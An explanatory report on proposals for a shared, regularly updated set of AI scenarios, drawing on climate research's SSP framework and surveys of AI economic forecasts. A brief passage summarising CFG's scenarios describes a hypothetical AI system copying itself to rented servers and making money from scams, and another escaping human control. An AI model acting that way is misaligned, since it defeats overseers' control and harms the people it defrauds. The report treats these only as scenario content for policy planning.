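# Proposals for a shared, regularly updated set of AI scenarios

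## What a shared scenario set is, and how climate research uses one

A shared scenario set is a small group of descriptions of the future that many research teams use as starting points for their studies. Each team keeps its own question and methods but takes the background conditions from the set. Climate research has long worked this way. Some researchers now want a similar set for artificial intelligence (AI), because people studying AI's future effects tend to invent new scenarios for each study, which makes the results hard to compare.

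Suppose one team estimates how AI will affect wages and another estimates how much electricity data centres will need. The wage team assumes that AI systems can do most office work by 2030, while the electricity team assumes slow progress until 2040. A reader can't combine their results because the assumptions conflict. If both teams study the same four futures, a reader can see the estimates for wages and electricity demand together for each future. If a second wage team gets a different figure for one of those futures, the disagreement must come from the teams' methods or from how they interpreted the description of that future.

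### Scenarios, forecasts and reference sets

A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, not a prediction that it will. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, uses the word in nearly the same sense. The glossary in its *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, an annex to its latest report on cutting emissions, states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

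A forecast is an estimate of how likely an outcome is or what value a quantity will take. An example is "There is a 30 percent chance that AI doubles economic growth by 2035." Events can count against a forecast. A scenario starts from a supposition, such as "Suppose AI systems can do most office work by 2030, but few firms adopt them." Events cannot refute a supposition, but a scenario can still fail if its parts contradict each other or if it is so far-fetched that nobody learns anything from working through it.

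This distinction is less clear in practice. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out the scenarios for the current round of a project in which climate-modelling groups around the world run the same experiments. They require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. This is a rough judgement of probability, though they don't assign numbers to it.

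Three more terms recur throughout. A narrative is the written storyline of a scenario. A driver is a factor that develops differently from one scenario to another, such as population growth in climate research, or the pace of capability gains and the speed of adoption in work on AI. A reference set is a small group of scenarios published for many separate studies to use as common inputs. It differs from the IPCC's "reference scenario", which is whichever scenario a given analysis uses as its point of comparison, often a world without new climate policy.

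Much writing about the future of AI serves a different purpose from a reference set. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a single detailed story, told largely month by month, that splits into two endings after a decision late in the plot. They offered it as a best guess, and the detail lets a reader check each causal step. It would be awkward to use as an input to other people's research. An economist studying wages would have to adopt many irrelevant details, and could compare only two futures, identical until late in the story, to see how much the results depend on the future assumed.

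The scenarios in a reference set cover the same period and differ along the same few drivers, so when a result changes between them, researchers have some hope of explaining why. This is harder with a collection of scenarios written separately. One may end in 2030 and depend mainly on regulation, while another runs to 2050 and depends mainly on the supply of chips, so a researcher who moves from one to the other changes both the period and the main driver at once.

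A consensus forecast pools many people's judgements into one figure or distribution, such as the median year in which a group of experts expects some capability to arrive. Pooling suits someone who wants to know what to expect, but it can hide how the experts disagree. If half of them foresee a boom and the other half a stall, the average is a moderate path that none of them believes in. A reference set would keep the boom and the stall as separate scenarios so that researchers could study each.

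A scientific assessment report reviews what published studies have found, as the IPCC's reports do for climate and the International AI Safety Report does for AI. A reference set has to exist before those studies are done. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme's book on the IPCC, describes common scenarios as essential to the panel's assessments because they align the assumptions of different disciplines before anyone tries to combine the findings.

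### Five societies and four atmospheres

Climate researchers use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) to describe how society might change and, separately, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) to describe how the atmosphere might change.

There are five SSPs, each consisting of a narrative and country-by-country data on population, education, urbanisation and income. The designers chose them to vary in how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate (Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2017, *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*). Four of the pathways cover the combinations of high and low difficulty, and the fifth is intermediate on both.

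| Pathway | Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting | Share of people in cities, 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | A gradual shift to inclusive development with low use of materials and energy | Easier | Easier | 92% |
| SSP2, Middle of the road | Past trends continue, with slow and uneven progress | Medium | Medium | 80% |
| SSP3, Regional rivalry | Nationalism and regional conflict; education and technology decline | Harder | Harder | 60% |
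| SSP4, Inequality | A widening gap between a connected high-tech society and poor low-tech ones | Easier | Harder | 92% |
| SSP5, Fossil-fuelled development | Rapid growth and strong human development, powered by fossil fuels | Harder | Easier | 92% |

Projections of population and income differ widely between the storylines. World population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5 and 12.6 billion in SSP3. Average income approaches $140,000 a year in SSP5 and stays around $20,000 in SSP3, in 2005 dollars adjusted for purchasing power.

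The narratives include information that the numbers lack. Riahi and colleagues point out that SSP1 and SSP5 reach the same urban share for different reasons. In SSP1 people want compact cities because they are efficient, while in SSP5 rapid technological change allows large-scale engineering that makes cities attractive. A researcher studying urban transport would need to know which reason applies. Our World in Data's plain-language guide, *What are the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)?*, describes the same two pathways as similarly optimistic about human development but very different on the environment.

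Each RCP is a path of greenhouse gas concentrations over the century, labelled by the radiative forcing it reaches in 2100. Radiative forcing is the change, in watts per square metre, that human activity and other influences have made to the balance between energy reaching the Earth and energy leaving it. A higher number means more warming. The original four RCPs were 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. Carbon Brief notes that their developers deliberately gave them no social storyline.

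The SSPs deliberately leave out new climate policy and damage from climate change. This makes them unrealistic as pictures of the century, but it lets researchers use them as common inputs. A team that wants to know what a carbon tax would achieve can add the tax to SSP2 and compare the result with SSP2 alone. If SSP2 already included a carbon tax, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the added tax. Likewise, a study of crop losses from warming would count those losses twice if the income figures already reflected them.

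The IPCC used to commission climate scenarios itself. The research community now produces them, while the IPCC keeps a facilitating role, according to *Scenarios*.

### The matrix

Researchers combine the two halves in a grid, with the societal pathways on one axis and the level of forcing on the other. Van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues (2013) proposed this grid in *A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research*. It now has five columns for the SSPs and seven rows for forcing levels, three more than the original RCPs supplied. Each cell is named after its column and row, so SSP1-2.6 combines the society of SSP1 with forcing of 2.6 watts per square metre. The IPCC used five cells as the core of its latest report on the physical science. Two of them pair SSP1 with low forcing, at 1.9 and 2.6, and the others are SSP2 at 4.5, SSP3 at 7.0 and SSP5 at 8.5.

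Researchers can read along a row of the grid to compare different societies under roughly the same climate. This shows how much of the harm from a given amount of warming depends on poverty, education or government. Moving down a column changes the climate for the same society, which shows what its population would gain from lower emissions and what it would have to do to achieve them.

Some cells in the grid stay empty because no modelling team found a workable route to them. For example, none of the teams that tried could bring SSP3, a divided and slow-growing world, down to 2.6. Riahi and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the combination is impossible in reality, since a model can fail for technical reasons and real politics can block a path that a model permits. At the top of the grid, only SSP5 without climate policy reached 8.5, a level whose plausibility was later disputed. SSP5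 is a rich society with a high capacity to adapt, so the set had no case of extreme warming in a poor and vulnerable world. Riahi and colleagues suggested adding one through a variant of SSP3. Such a gap matters more in a shared set than in a single study because it affects every team that relies on the set.

### One combination, from storyline to impacts

SSP1-2.6 began with expert teams writing a narrative of a world turning toward sustainability. Groups of five to ten specialists translated the narrative into tables that described in words the assumptions modellers should make, such as those about technology, resources and lifestyles. Demographers then projected population and education for each country, and other researchers projected urbanisation. Three economic teams separately projected national income, and Riahi and colleagues adopted one team's projections as the standard version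 for all five SSPs.

These figures went into integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy to energy, farming, land use and emissions. Six modelling teams took part in the exercise. For each SSP, one team's run became the "marker", the version recommended to other researchers. The SSP1 marker came from IMAGE, a model at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. With no new climate policy, SSP1 ends the century at about 5 watts per square metre, the lowest of the five societies but still nearly double the target.

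The modellers therefore added climate policy, using another set of shared assumptions about what kind of policy each society could manage. The assumptions for SSP1 are favourable. Countries cooperate from 2020 on, and emissions controls work as well on farms and forests as on power stations and factories. With these assumptions, the IMAGE run reached 2.6 watts per square metre with an average carbon price over the century of about $9 per tonne of carbon dioxide, discounted at 5 percent a year. The marker run for SSP5 needed a price of about $25 to reach the same level.

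Some of the difference may come from the models rather than the two societies, because the markers came from different models, and models disagree a good deal even on the same storyline. For SSP2 at 2.6, the price ran from $10 to $110 depending on the team. This is why Riahi and colleagues wanted several models for each SSP and several SSPs for each model. Researchers can then compare models on one storyline to see how much the choice of model matters, and compare storylines within one model to see how much the assumptions matter. Neither comparison is possible when each team uses its own scenarios.

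This stage produces a path of emissions and land use to 2100, which climate-modelling groups feed into their models. In the previous round, they started from concentrations of carbon dioxide. In the current one, most runs start from emissions, and each model calculates how much carbon dioxide stays in the air. The results include temperature, rainfall and humidity, and those for SSP1-2.6 correspond to warming limited to roughly 2 °C. Because all the groups start with the same emissions, the spread among their results reflects uncertainty about the climate rather than about society.

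Runs of this kind take a lot of computing time, so the list of scenarios has to be short. The current list has seven, which Van Vuuren and colleagues name after the course of emissions: High, High-to-Low, Medium, Medium-to-Low, Low, Very Low and Low-to-Negative. The list no longer uses labels such as SSP1-2.6, but the modelling teams again built their emissions paths on various SSPs, mainly because the data already existed. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a short explainer from the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium (IAMC), the highest path is now lower than in earlier sets, and in preliminary estimates for the lowest path, warming no longer stays below 1.5 °C.

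Researchers study impacts last, and in the previous round they had to wait about five years for the climate results. They convert the climate output to regional scale, correct its known biases and combine it with the social data. A study of deaths from heat under SSP1-2.6, for example, would take the number of very hot days from the climate models, and the number, age and education of the people exposed from SSP1. The 2019 global assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, based its "global sustainability" scenario on SSP1-2.6, and that scenario had the lowest risks to biodiversity of the futures it compared.

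An impact team can combine climate results with a different society from the one that produced the emissions. Very different societies can produce about the same forcing, and Van Vuuren and colleagues intend the climate results for use with many social pathways. The heat researchers could therefore keep the temperatures from SSP1-2.6, replace the population of SSP1 with that of SSP4, and estimate how many more people would die of the same heat in a more unequal world, without new climate model runs.

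## The case for common AI scenarios, and who has made it

Research on AI has no counterpart to the SSPs, and no paper, think-tank report or forum post appears to propose a separate set of AI scenarios for many studies to share. The closest proposal, in a 2024 commentary, is to add AI to the SSPs themselves. Other researchers have asked for more scenario work, comparable forecasts, or an AI equivalent of the IPCC. A few have started to reuse scenarios from other people's studies.

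### Adding AI to the climate pathways

In *Chasing artificial intelligence in shared socioeconomic pathways* (2024), Carlsen, Nykvist and colleagues want climate researchers to account for AI in the SSPs. The pathways run to the end of the century, and AI already influences how societies develop. SEI, the Stockholm research institute where three of the four authors work, summarises the paper as arguing that AI could affect every driver in the SSPs and quickly make today's scenarios obsolete.

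Their aim is to keep climate scenarios credible. Revised SSPs would be less useful for making studies of AI comparable, because the five pathways differ in many respects at once. If AI advanced quickly in SSP5 and slowly in SSP3, an economist comparing the two could not tell how much of the difference in wages came from AI. She would need at least two courses of AI progress within the same society. Three such courses in each of the five societies would make fifteen combinations, a second grid in addition to the one climate researchers already use. The periods don't match well either, since many AI scenarios stop around 2030. However, the SSPs already have data, modelling teams and users, which a separate set of AI scenarios would have to find.

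In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) added AI computing as a sector to the Global Change Analysis Model, a long-term model of energy, the economy and climate. Such models rarely represent AI computing explicitly. They ran scenarios for the United States with different paths for AI services, the energy that computing needs and the wider economy. AI's electricity demand stays moderate if efficiency keeps improving, but rising incomes drive demand by mid-century if the improvements slow down or level off. Because the same growth in AI services can lead to quite different demand for power, energy researchers would need a common set of scenarios to describe more than what AI can do.

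CFG, a European think tank, drew on the SSPs used in climate research when it wrote its AI scenarios. It learned from them that AI futures should be considered within wider patterns of governance, inequality and environmental pressure.

### Requests for more scenarios and comparable forecasts

*Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 computing papers from the preceding decade that used scenario-building methods, including some about AI. Most recommendations that resemble a call for a common set of scenarios are calls for more or better scenario work.

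Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used the Delphi technique to draw up a research agenda in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In this technique, experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and then rate the resulting ideas. Of the 32 experts invited, 15 took part and 12 completed the ratings of importance and feasibility. The agenda's topics include "concrete scenarios", indicators, models of AI progress and long-term forecasting. The highest priorities included testing forecasts before all of them have come due, making forecasts useful for decisions, and judging the quality of measures of AI performance. The agenda supports research on scenarios but doesn't include a proposal for a shared set.

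Two forum posts from the research group Convergence Analysis argue more strongly for scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends them for studying existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It argues that experts' predictions on this subject are unreliable and that forecasters have no similar past events from which to estimate a probability. *AI Clarity*, the group's research agenda, responds to disagreement about how large the risk is and which threats account for it. It focuses on futures in which transformative AI arrives within about ten years, because society would then have little time to prepare. That focus is sensible for one group's research but would be too narrow for a shared set, which people with other expectations would also have to use.

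Some projects share scenarios among participants in a single exercise. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and FLI, an organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology, wrote four scenarios set in 2030 and used them to begin a workshop project with about 20 participants. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a similar use, in which scenarios give people from different fields "a shared, concrete future" to discuss. A reference set would offer a similar benefit beyond a single meeting.

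Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, address the problem of comparing studies more directly. They discuss forecasts of the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They want forecasters to adopt standard question formats and standard rules for deciding whether a forecast came true. In one survey they discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two events sound much alike.

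They also want someone to compile the assumptions behind the leading forecasting models, so that researchers can see which assumptions make the predictions differ. Their examples of such models are Biological Anchors, which relies on comparisons with the human brain's computing capacity, and Tom Davidson's model of how AI could speed up its own development.

Standard questions would give forecasters the same thing to predict, and a record of assumptions would let readers compare models after they are built. A reference set would supply common assumptions before the work starts. Sarma and colleagues don't ask for a reference set, and some of their advice is in tension with the idea. They want a wider range of methods, and they consider a clear account of why experts disagree more valuable than consensus.

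Proposals modeled on the IPCC mostly concern its reports. Carnegie Endowment (2024) recommends that the United Nations consider periodic scientific reports on AI, with deep involvement from member states. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, run pilots in forming scientific consensus, using lessons from the IPCC. Both proposals would help governments learn what researchers agree on, but would not give researchers shared scenarios to study. The nine "Grand Challenges" that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) put to economists in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* do not include a shared set of scenarios either.

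Some researchers have borrowed existing scenarios that suited their work. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026), a study of where to build data centres, uses four paths for data-centre growth based on work by the International Energy Agency. They range from "Headwinds", with slow growth in demand, to "Lift-Off", with strong AI adoption. The study pairs each path with nine climate-policy pathways from an existing framework, which gives 36 combinations.

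Economists have also reused scenarios written for another purpose. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) set out three scenarios of AI progress for a survey. *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 Money and Banking commentary on US monetary policy, used the same three to examine how far the Federal Reserve could trust its usual guides in each. It also urged the Fed to publish regular evidence on which scenario is unfolding. This borrowing suggests that researchers will use common scenarios when suitable ones are available. It also means that a set designed for an electricity report or a questionnaire could become standard by accident.

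### Different futures behind the estimates

Nobody has argued at length for a separate set of AI scenarios, so the case for one has to draw on this related work. It rests on four claims: that studies assume different AI futures, that this hides why their results differ, that common inputs would make it possible to tell disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its effects, and that this benefit would outweigh the loss of variety.

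The most striking support for the first claim comes from forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade, which range from 0.1 to 30 percent according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The economists Daron Acemoglu and Anton Korinek have published figures far apart in this range, and Karger and colleagues summarise both.

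Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, the growth in output that increases in labour and capital don't explain. He divides the economy's work into tasks and adds up the gains from those AI can affect. The total is small because he judges most of these tasks to be of low value, too hard for AI to do reliably, or both. In Korinek's 2024 model of an economy after AGI, productivity could grow by more than 18 percent a year, while wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

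Over ten years, Acemoglu's figure would raise productivity by less than 1 percent, while growth of 18 percent a year would multiply it more than fivefold. Acemoglu estimates what realistic adoption would achieve in the near term, while Korinek asks what would follow if machines could do nearly all work. The results are compatible, since AI could add very little to productivity for a decade and then a great deal after AGI. The figures alone don't show whether the two economists would make different predictions for the same scenario.

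But different assumptions about AI can't explain every gap. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimate Karger and colleagues also report, start from the tasks that GPT-4, released in 2023, could perform with supporting software. Like Acemoglu, they estimate the effects of AI at roughly its present level, but they find gains of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times his figure. Their result depends on how widely firms adopt AI and how many tasks firms can profitably automate. A shared description of AI's abilities would not remove the differences on these points.

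Studies that use explicit scenarios also vary different things. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that assumed rapid technical progress in every scenario and varied adoption over five years. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and organisations' habits slow adoption. In the "runaway diffusion" scenario, adoption accelerates across the economy. Karger and colleagues instead varied what AI can do and left their respondents to judge adoption. The economists in their survey gave rapid progress an average probability of 14 percent. If the two teams mean something similar by "rapid", the IMF's baseline assumes progress that those economists consider unlikely.

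A third study varies the economic consequences themselves. Douglas Elmendorf, Karen Dynan and Louise Sheiner examine how AI could change the US federal budget in four scenarios. The Center Square, a news service, describes these as running from broad productivity gains to major and permanent job losses. Job losses are an assumption in their study but a result in Karger and colleagues' survey. To connect the two, a reader would first have to work out what kind of AI progress could cause the losses in the budget scenarios.

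It is less clear that such differences hide the reasons for conflicting results, since a patient reader can often find those reasons when authors state their assumptions. AI Frontiers, for example, traces the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions. The record that Sarma and colleagues recommend would make such analysis easier.

Still, two careful attempts to explain the disagreement over AI's economic effects have reached opposite conclusions. In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", meaning that people differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues concluded that economists differ mainly over what capable AI would do to the economy. Reading published studies closely may not settle the question, because they don't show what results Acemoglu's method would give for the future Korinek describes.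 Someone has to do the calculation, and they might find that a method built around the tasks of today's economy gives no sensible answer for an economy after AGI.

### Separating AI progress from its effects

Suppose two teams estimate how much AI will add to annual economic growth. Team A assumes slow AI progress and estimates 0.2 percentage points, while Team B assumes rapid progress and estimates 3.5. A reader can't tell how much of the 3.3-point gap comes from the assumptions and how much from the models. Both teams then run both scenarios and get the results below. All the numbers are invented.

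| Added growth, percentage points a year (invented) | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The two models' results differ by only 0.3 points under slow progress but by 2.7 points under rapid progress. The economists now know to compare how the models treat very capable AI, and can leave the rest for later.

In the table, though, the scenario's and the model's shares of the original gap depend on which is changed first. Starting from Team A's published result, changing the scenario first adds 0.6 points, and changing the model then adds 2.7. In the other order, the model adds 0.3 points and the scenario 3.0. Both orders total 3.3 points, but they give opposite answers about which factor is more important. The order matters whenever the effect of a scenario depends on the model. Averaging the two orders gives 1.8 points for the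 scenario and 1.5 for the model, but the average is only a convention. Researchers would do better to publish all four results.

Existing studies fill in parts of such a table. The AI company Anthropic has published what amounts to a single row. Its researchers built an economic model that calculates paths for growth, wages and unemployment until 2030 from assumptions about how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it, how much it raises productivity and how far it replaces workers. Readers can see how much each assumption matters in this model, but not whether another model would respond in the same way.

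Karger and colleagues collected forecasts for several scenarios from people instead of models. They described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

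Each respondent gave a probability for every scenario, then forecast economic outcomes both overall and assuming a given scenario occurred. The economists' median forecast for annual growth in 2030 was 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress.

Karger and colleagues then asked where the spread in these forecasts came from. They measured the spread as variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and began with a standard identity:

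Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is economic growth, S is the scenario and E stands for an average. The first term on the right is the average variance of growth within a scenario. The second is the variance of the scenarios' average growth rates. They then split each term into the uncertainty that individual economists expressed and the disagreement between economists. The shares for growth in 2030 were as follows.

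| Share of variance in forecasts of 2030 growth | Individual economists' uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the pace of AI progress accounts for 0.3 percent of the variance, while disagreement about what a given level of progress would do to growth accounts for 16.1 percent, about 50 times as much. The gap is similar for growth in 2050, at 0.3 and 19.4 percent, and wider for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, at 0.2 and 39.7 percent.

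The economists did disagree about the pace of AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. This had little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them expected fairly similar growth in all three scenarios. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7 to 20 percent adds about 0.13 points to expected growth. If it added 16 points, bringing growth close to the rate in Korinek's model, the same change in probability would add about two points. The finding therefore applies to people who expect modest effects even from very capable AI. Among people who expect explosive growth, disagreement about the pace of progress could matter far more, as Cunningham thought.

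The method also has weaknesses. Each scenario combines research, coding, creative work and robotics, so two economists could imagine different AI systems under the same label, and some of their apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. They also had to exclude 11 to 21 percent of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the overall forecasts were mathematically inconsistent with the forecasts for the rapid scenario.

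Even so, the survey is the best evidence that common scenarios can do what their supporters would want. Without them, Karger and colleagues could not have measured the two kinds of disagreement separately. But the result also gives less reason to expect that a common set would bring estimates close together. If economists differ mostly about the effects of AI, their estimates will still differ after they agree on which AI future to study. Readers would see more clearly what the disagreement is about. Sarma and colleagues say decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, models or values.

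### What researchers would give up

A widely used set of scenarios can limit what people think about. *Monitoring Sustainable Global Development Along Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (2023) cites a count of more than 1,370 studies that had used the SSPs by 2020. It notes that policymakers and researchers working on emissions cuts tend to concentrate on a single scenario, which can limit their understanding. Even a carefully chosen set of four scenarios would offer little variety if most studies used the same one.

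Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for people's tendency to stay too close to the first figure or description they see. Karger and colleagues suspect that it affected their survey of economists, which displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. The economists' forecasts for rapid AI progress mostly stayed within the range of past experience, perhaps partly because of this display. A well-known AI scenario could similarly influence people who read it before forming their own view.

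Teams that used a common set would also share its errors. If ten teams each make their own assumption about AI progress, and their errors are independent and of similar size, the errors partly cancel. The typical error in the average of the ten assumptions is then about a third of a single team's. If all ten take the assumption from one set, none of the error cancels. The SSPs' lack of a case with extreme warming in a poor society was a shared error of this kind. AI researchers' assumptions are already not independent. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. A common set would make this problem worse if its authors came from the same circles, but could reduce it if they deliberately included futures that those circles neglect.

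The most unusual objection is that a published scenario may help bring about the future it describes. Sarma and colleagues take Moore's law as their example. In the 1960s the engineer Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip was increasing regularly. The US semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies invested to keep up with it. Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew it would fall behind if it did not keep pace. Expectations about AI can have a similar effect. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make governments complacent.

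Sarma and colleagues also see benefits in this influence. The roadmaps helped companies, investors and governments to plan together, and shared expectations about AI could help them coordinate safety research and regulation. The comparison with scenarios is also imperfect, because Moore's law gave the industry one curve to follow, and companies can't all follow four conflicting futures. The danger would grow if readers came to treat one of the four as the expected future. The climate literature reports the same habit of concentrating on a single scenario.

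Supporters of a common set can make its use optional, so that nobody has to abandon a scenario that suits a particular question. But if most studies used the set, a team that ignored it would still find its results harder to compare and perhaps harder to publish.

They can also choose scenarios that differ sharply from one another, so that the set doesn't contain only minor variations on one expected future. The United Nations policy brief *AI Assisted Scenario Building for Sustainable Development* (2024) compares two ways to assess how different the scenarios in a set are, an analytical method and a large language model, using the five SSPs as the test case. Even with sharply different scenarios, a researcher could still pick the middle one and ignore the others, unless journals or funders expected results for at least two.

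The remaining reply is to leave room for scenarios from outside the set, as climate researchers already do. IAMC's *Call for scenario submissions to the Scenario Compass Initiative* invites every modelling team to contribute to a common database, and accepts any scenario data that the research community considers worth keeping. A similar database for AI scenarios would keep neglected ones available until someone wanted to study them, and would let the people who write the common set see what they had left out.

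Teams could also run one or two common scenarios alongside their own, which would preserve most of the present variety and give readers results to compare. For an economic model that runs in minutes, the extra work would be small once the team had translated the scenarios into the model's terms. A survey would require more extra work because every added scenario lengthens the questionnaire. Karger and colleagues asked for full ranges of outcomes only overall and for the rapid scenario, and had to infer the combined ranges for slow and moderate progress from those answers.

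## What the set would contain

Before researchers can run a common scenario, someone has to choose a few futures to write up. There is no proposal for a shared AI set to go by, so the best guide is how people have chosen AI scenarios for other purposes. The methods behind three recent sets are documented in enough detail to compare. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) finished one in 2025, and the UK government and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each published one in 2026.

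### From millions of combinations to a handful

The usual method starts with a list of drivers. A team gives each driver a few possible values, discards the combinations that make no sense, and picks a small, varied group from the rest. Convergence Analysis calls the drivers "strategic parameters" and points out that the right list depends on what the scenarios are for.

Choosing scenarios is easy with one or two drivers. Korinek once used a single driver, the arrival of AGI, with three values: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. Anthropic has used another, the difficulty of making AI safe, also with three values. Convergence Analysis crosses the two to get a grid of nine scenarios. The combinations matter because whether later AGI looks better can depend on how hard safety is. Later AGI leaves more time to prepare, but if safety turns out to be easy, people might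 prefer to have the benefits sooner.

Longer lists of drivers quickly become unmanageable. Ten drivers with five values each give 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Convergence Analysis puts the limit for reasoning by hand at around four to six drivers. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield had 486 combinations and instead tested the law against each driver separately, so they mostly couldn't see how the drivers interact.

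General morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many factors that are hard to measure, can reduce the work by comparing pairs of values instead of whole scenarios. Ten drivers with five values each form 45 pairs of drivers, and each of those has 25 pairs of values, so the team makes 1,125 judgements instead of nearly ten million. Ruling out one pair of values removes the 390,625 scenarios that contain it. For example, a team might decide that AI can't replace most office workers while it is still bad at most office work.

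Kilian and colleagues, whose study Convergence Analysis describes, applied the technique to 14 drivers, which have 15,116,544 possible combinations, and produced four scenarios. They used experts' forecasts to decide which values belong together, so the scenarios represent clusters of expert opinion. That would be a drawback in a reference set, which should include futures that most experts neglect.

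### CFG: from 25 drivers to five scenarios

CFG began with 25 drivers that could change major decisions about AI, such as where to invest billions or whether to sign an international agreement. To cut the list to nine, it dropped causes that matter mainly through other drivers, such as a recession that leaves AI companies short of money. It also dropped consequences, including job losses and the number of people who use AI.

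Each of the remaining nine is a yes-or-no question, usually with a threshold. Could AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster? Is one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors? Have at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models? The other six drivers are:

- useful AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own
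- guardrails against misuse
- a reliable method of alignment, which means making AI share its developers' goals
- a narrow US lead over China
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run
- an escalating race between the US and Chinese governments

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9 = 512 combinations of answers. CFG describes four rules for discarding some of them:

- It ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, because governments would then have less reason to treat AI as a security priority.
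- It ruled out a developer with a year's lead in a world where the US is less than a year ahead of China, unless an international agreement coordinates development.
- It set aside worlds with neither automated research nor a solution to alignment, because unsolved alignment seemed less pressing there.
- It set aside worlds with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse.

Applying all four rules leaves 210 combinations. CFG reduced these to about ten narratives by grouping similar combinations and keeping those its team considered most relevant to policy. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on judgement, and another team starting from the same nine questions could have reached a different ten.

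The rules also involve judgement. The second makes sense if the leading developer is American, but a Chinese company with a year's lead would also meet both conditions as CFG words them, so the rule excludes that future too. The fourth excludes scenarios in which open models exist without serious misuse. CFG acknowledges that these are plausible, but left them out because misuse is more relevant to policymakers who want to prepare, and because it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. This exclusion would matter more in a shared set, since an economist studying the benefits of open models would need those scenarios.

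The ten narratives became five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* introduces them through two questions: whether automated research leads to fast progress, and whether one actor dominates development.

In "Plateau", AI reaches technical limits. Either investors pull out and people are left with useful but modest tools, or criminals use freely available agents for a wave of hacking. In "Big AI", five American companies dominate, and their agents work like interns who need frequent guidance. Europe either builds a competitive alternative or becomes dependent on them.

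The central event in "Diplomacy" is an accident in which an AI system copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from scams, before its developer shuts it down. Governments respond by cooperating, which leads either to a licensing treaty or to a fragile pause. In "Arms race", secret state projects in the US and China lead either to a war over Taiwan or to a tense balance between rival blocs. In "Take-off", the most extreme scenario, AI far surpasses people and, in one ending, escapes their control.

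The stories begin in mid-2025 and end between 2028 and 2032. CFG consulted 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government, and excluded people with direct ties to industry. In its first draft, CFG assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so CFG wrote an ending for each. All the stories include government policies, such as banning open models, signing treaties and nationalising research.

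### The UK's five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is the closest thing to a reference set already in use, although it serves one government's policy teams rather than researchers. The office, which advises ministers on science, wants departments to use the scenarios as a shared baseline for long-term planning. It produced them with the UK's AI Security Institute and technology ministry.

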